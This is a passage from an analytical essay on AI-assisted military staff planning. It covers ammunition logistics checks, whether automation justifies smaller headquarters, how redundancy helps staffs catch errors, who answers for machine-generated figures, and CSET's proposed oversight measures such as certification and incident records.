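The early delivery works even in the worst case. After the attack on the hill, the battery has 120 rounds, which will last 48 minutes if it has to fire 300 in two hours. The shells must arrive by 1048, and the plan allows 18 minutes for delay. The trucks also finish before 2nd Battalion needs the road, which the officer would not have noticed by looking only at ammunition.

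Confirming the data comes first because the missing 30 rounds change every later figure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the Army's logistics status reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An Army software team is working on a digital replacement, and the two researchers propose that the military's existing targeting software keep a draft ammunition order constantly updated for a commander to review. The staff would then spend almost no time on the arithmetic, but the telephone call would matter more because an error in the battery's count would go straight into the order.

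It may be better to swap the second and third steps. If flags draw attention away from everything else, a reviewer might find more omissions by writing down the main concerns before switching the flags on. The airline pilots who had to draw their own routes noticed a danger that most of the others overlooked, which is some evidence for this order. But reading the flags first is faster and may be the only choice for a staff with ten minutes. An experiment could compare the two orders by giving the same plans to two groups of officers.

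### Fewer people, or fewer experts?

Automatic checks leave a staff with less routine work, and some officers and companies conclude that headquarters should shrink. Richards and Arrington want smaller staffs with more expertise per officer. Such staffs could disperse more easily and would be harder for an enemy to detect. They would cut the staff who produce information and keep most of those who coordinate it and take responsibility for it. The Republic of Agora (2025) similarly argues that small staffs could plan faster than large ones and give commanders more time to think. Scale AI calls manual review of every piece of data a "fatal bottleneck".

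In 2022, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used an AI-enabled system called Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The first experiment, in 2020, had not gone especially well. The comparison shows how much labour software can save, but not how many errors the 20 missed that the 2,000 would have caught.

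Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a smaller comparison, in which a team of 14 students did mission analysis largely by hand and a team of two built AI agents to do it. Because the teams differed in both size and software, the experiment cannot show what the second team lost by having only two people. A third team of 14 students using the agents would help separate the effects.

Richards and Arrington recognise that removing too many people takes away the redundancy that helps a headquarters survive the loss of a section chief or a network link. The same redundancy helps a staff notice a wrong figure. Suppose five officers see a wrong fuel rate and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing the error. At least one will notice it 67 per cent of the time. With two officers the chance falls to 36 per cent, and each would need a 43 per cent chance of noticing the error to match the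 five. The case for small expert staffs therefore depends on whether the remaining officers are about twice as good at noticing errors.

They may find it hard to stay that good. Richards and Arrington would concentrate the cuts in work such as maintaining running estimates, but updating the fuel estimate every day teaches a logistics officer what a normal figure looks like, which an officer who only reads the software's estimate may never learn. Canter (2026) warns in *Automating the Action Officer* that too much automation will weaken a workforce's critical thinking. He also warns against automating unevenly, because teams that depend on one another would then work at very different speeds. An operations section might change the plan every few minutes while the logistics section is still telephoning batteries about the previous version.

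Probasco and colleagues expect organisations to put pressure on commanders to "do more with less", and recommend working out where software can replace people and where it can only help them. Richards and Arrington propose testing new staff designs at one headquarters. This trial would also need planted errors, because without them it could show that a smaller staff was faster but not that it missed wrong figures.

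### Who answers for the plan

A commander who approves a machine-generated plan is as responsible for it as for one written by people, because planning software does not change the Army's rules on who chooses a course of action and accepts its risks.

Deciding who answers for a figure in the plan is harder. In a handmade plan, the commander can ask the logistics officer where a fuel rate came from. If a contractor wrote the rate into the software three years ago, the logistics officer may not know. Canter considers a chain of human accountability essential to good government and fears that too much automation will break it. The Republic of Agora's article recommends audit trails that show how AI agents reached their recommendations. If a trail recorded the source and date of each figure, and the last officer to confirm it, the commander would know which officer to ask.

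CSET recommends five measures for units that use AI in decisions, and Probasco and colleagues describe them in detail. The measures concern people and organisations, and no trial has tested them yet.

- **Conditions for use.** A commander should set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use the software, and be able to withdraw permission when they change. The US Navy already does this with a ship's defensive gun that can fire on its own, which crews switch to automatic only under strict conditions.
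- **Training and qualification.** Operators should learn in the classroom and through practice. Those involved in lethal decisions could also have to pass an examination matched to their role.
- **Certification.** Leaders should check often, or even continuously, that a whole unit can use the software to carry out a commander's intent, and should share its performance records with specialists in testing.
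- **A Responsible AI officer.** Like a safety officer, this person would advise colleagues and report incidents.
- **Incident records.** The military should keep a central, searchable collection of software faults and user mistakes, and consider making some of it public.

Certification would be especially useful after the program's rules change, because officers may still trust the program based on how it worked before. A Responsible AI officer could warn colleagues that the software ignores cloud cover but might not recognise a wrong fuel rate, so the post cannot replace a logistician whose job the headquarters has cut.

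Incident records would help most with rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in one plan in 100. A headquarters that reviews 20 plans has an 18 per cent chance of receiving at least one with the fault. Across ten such headquarters, the chance rises to 87 per cent. Somebody still has to recognise the fault the first time, but if the headquarters pool their records, the other nine can then search their own plans for it.
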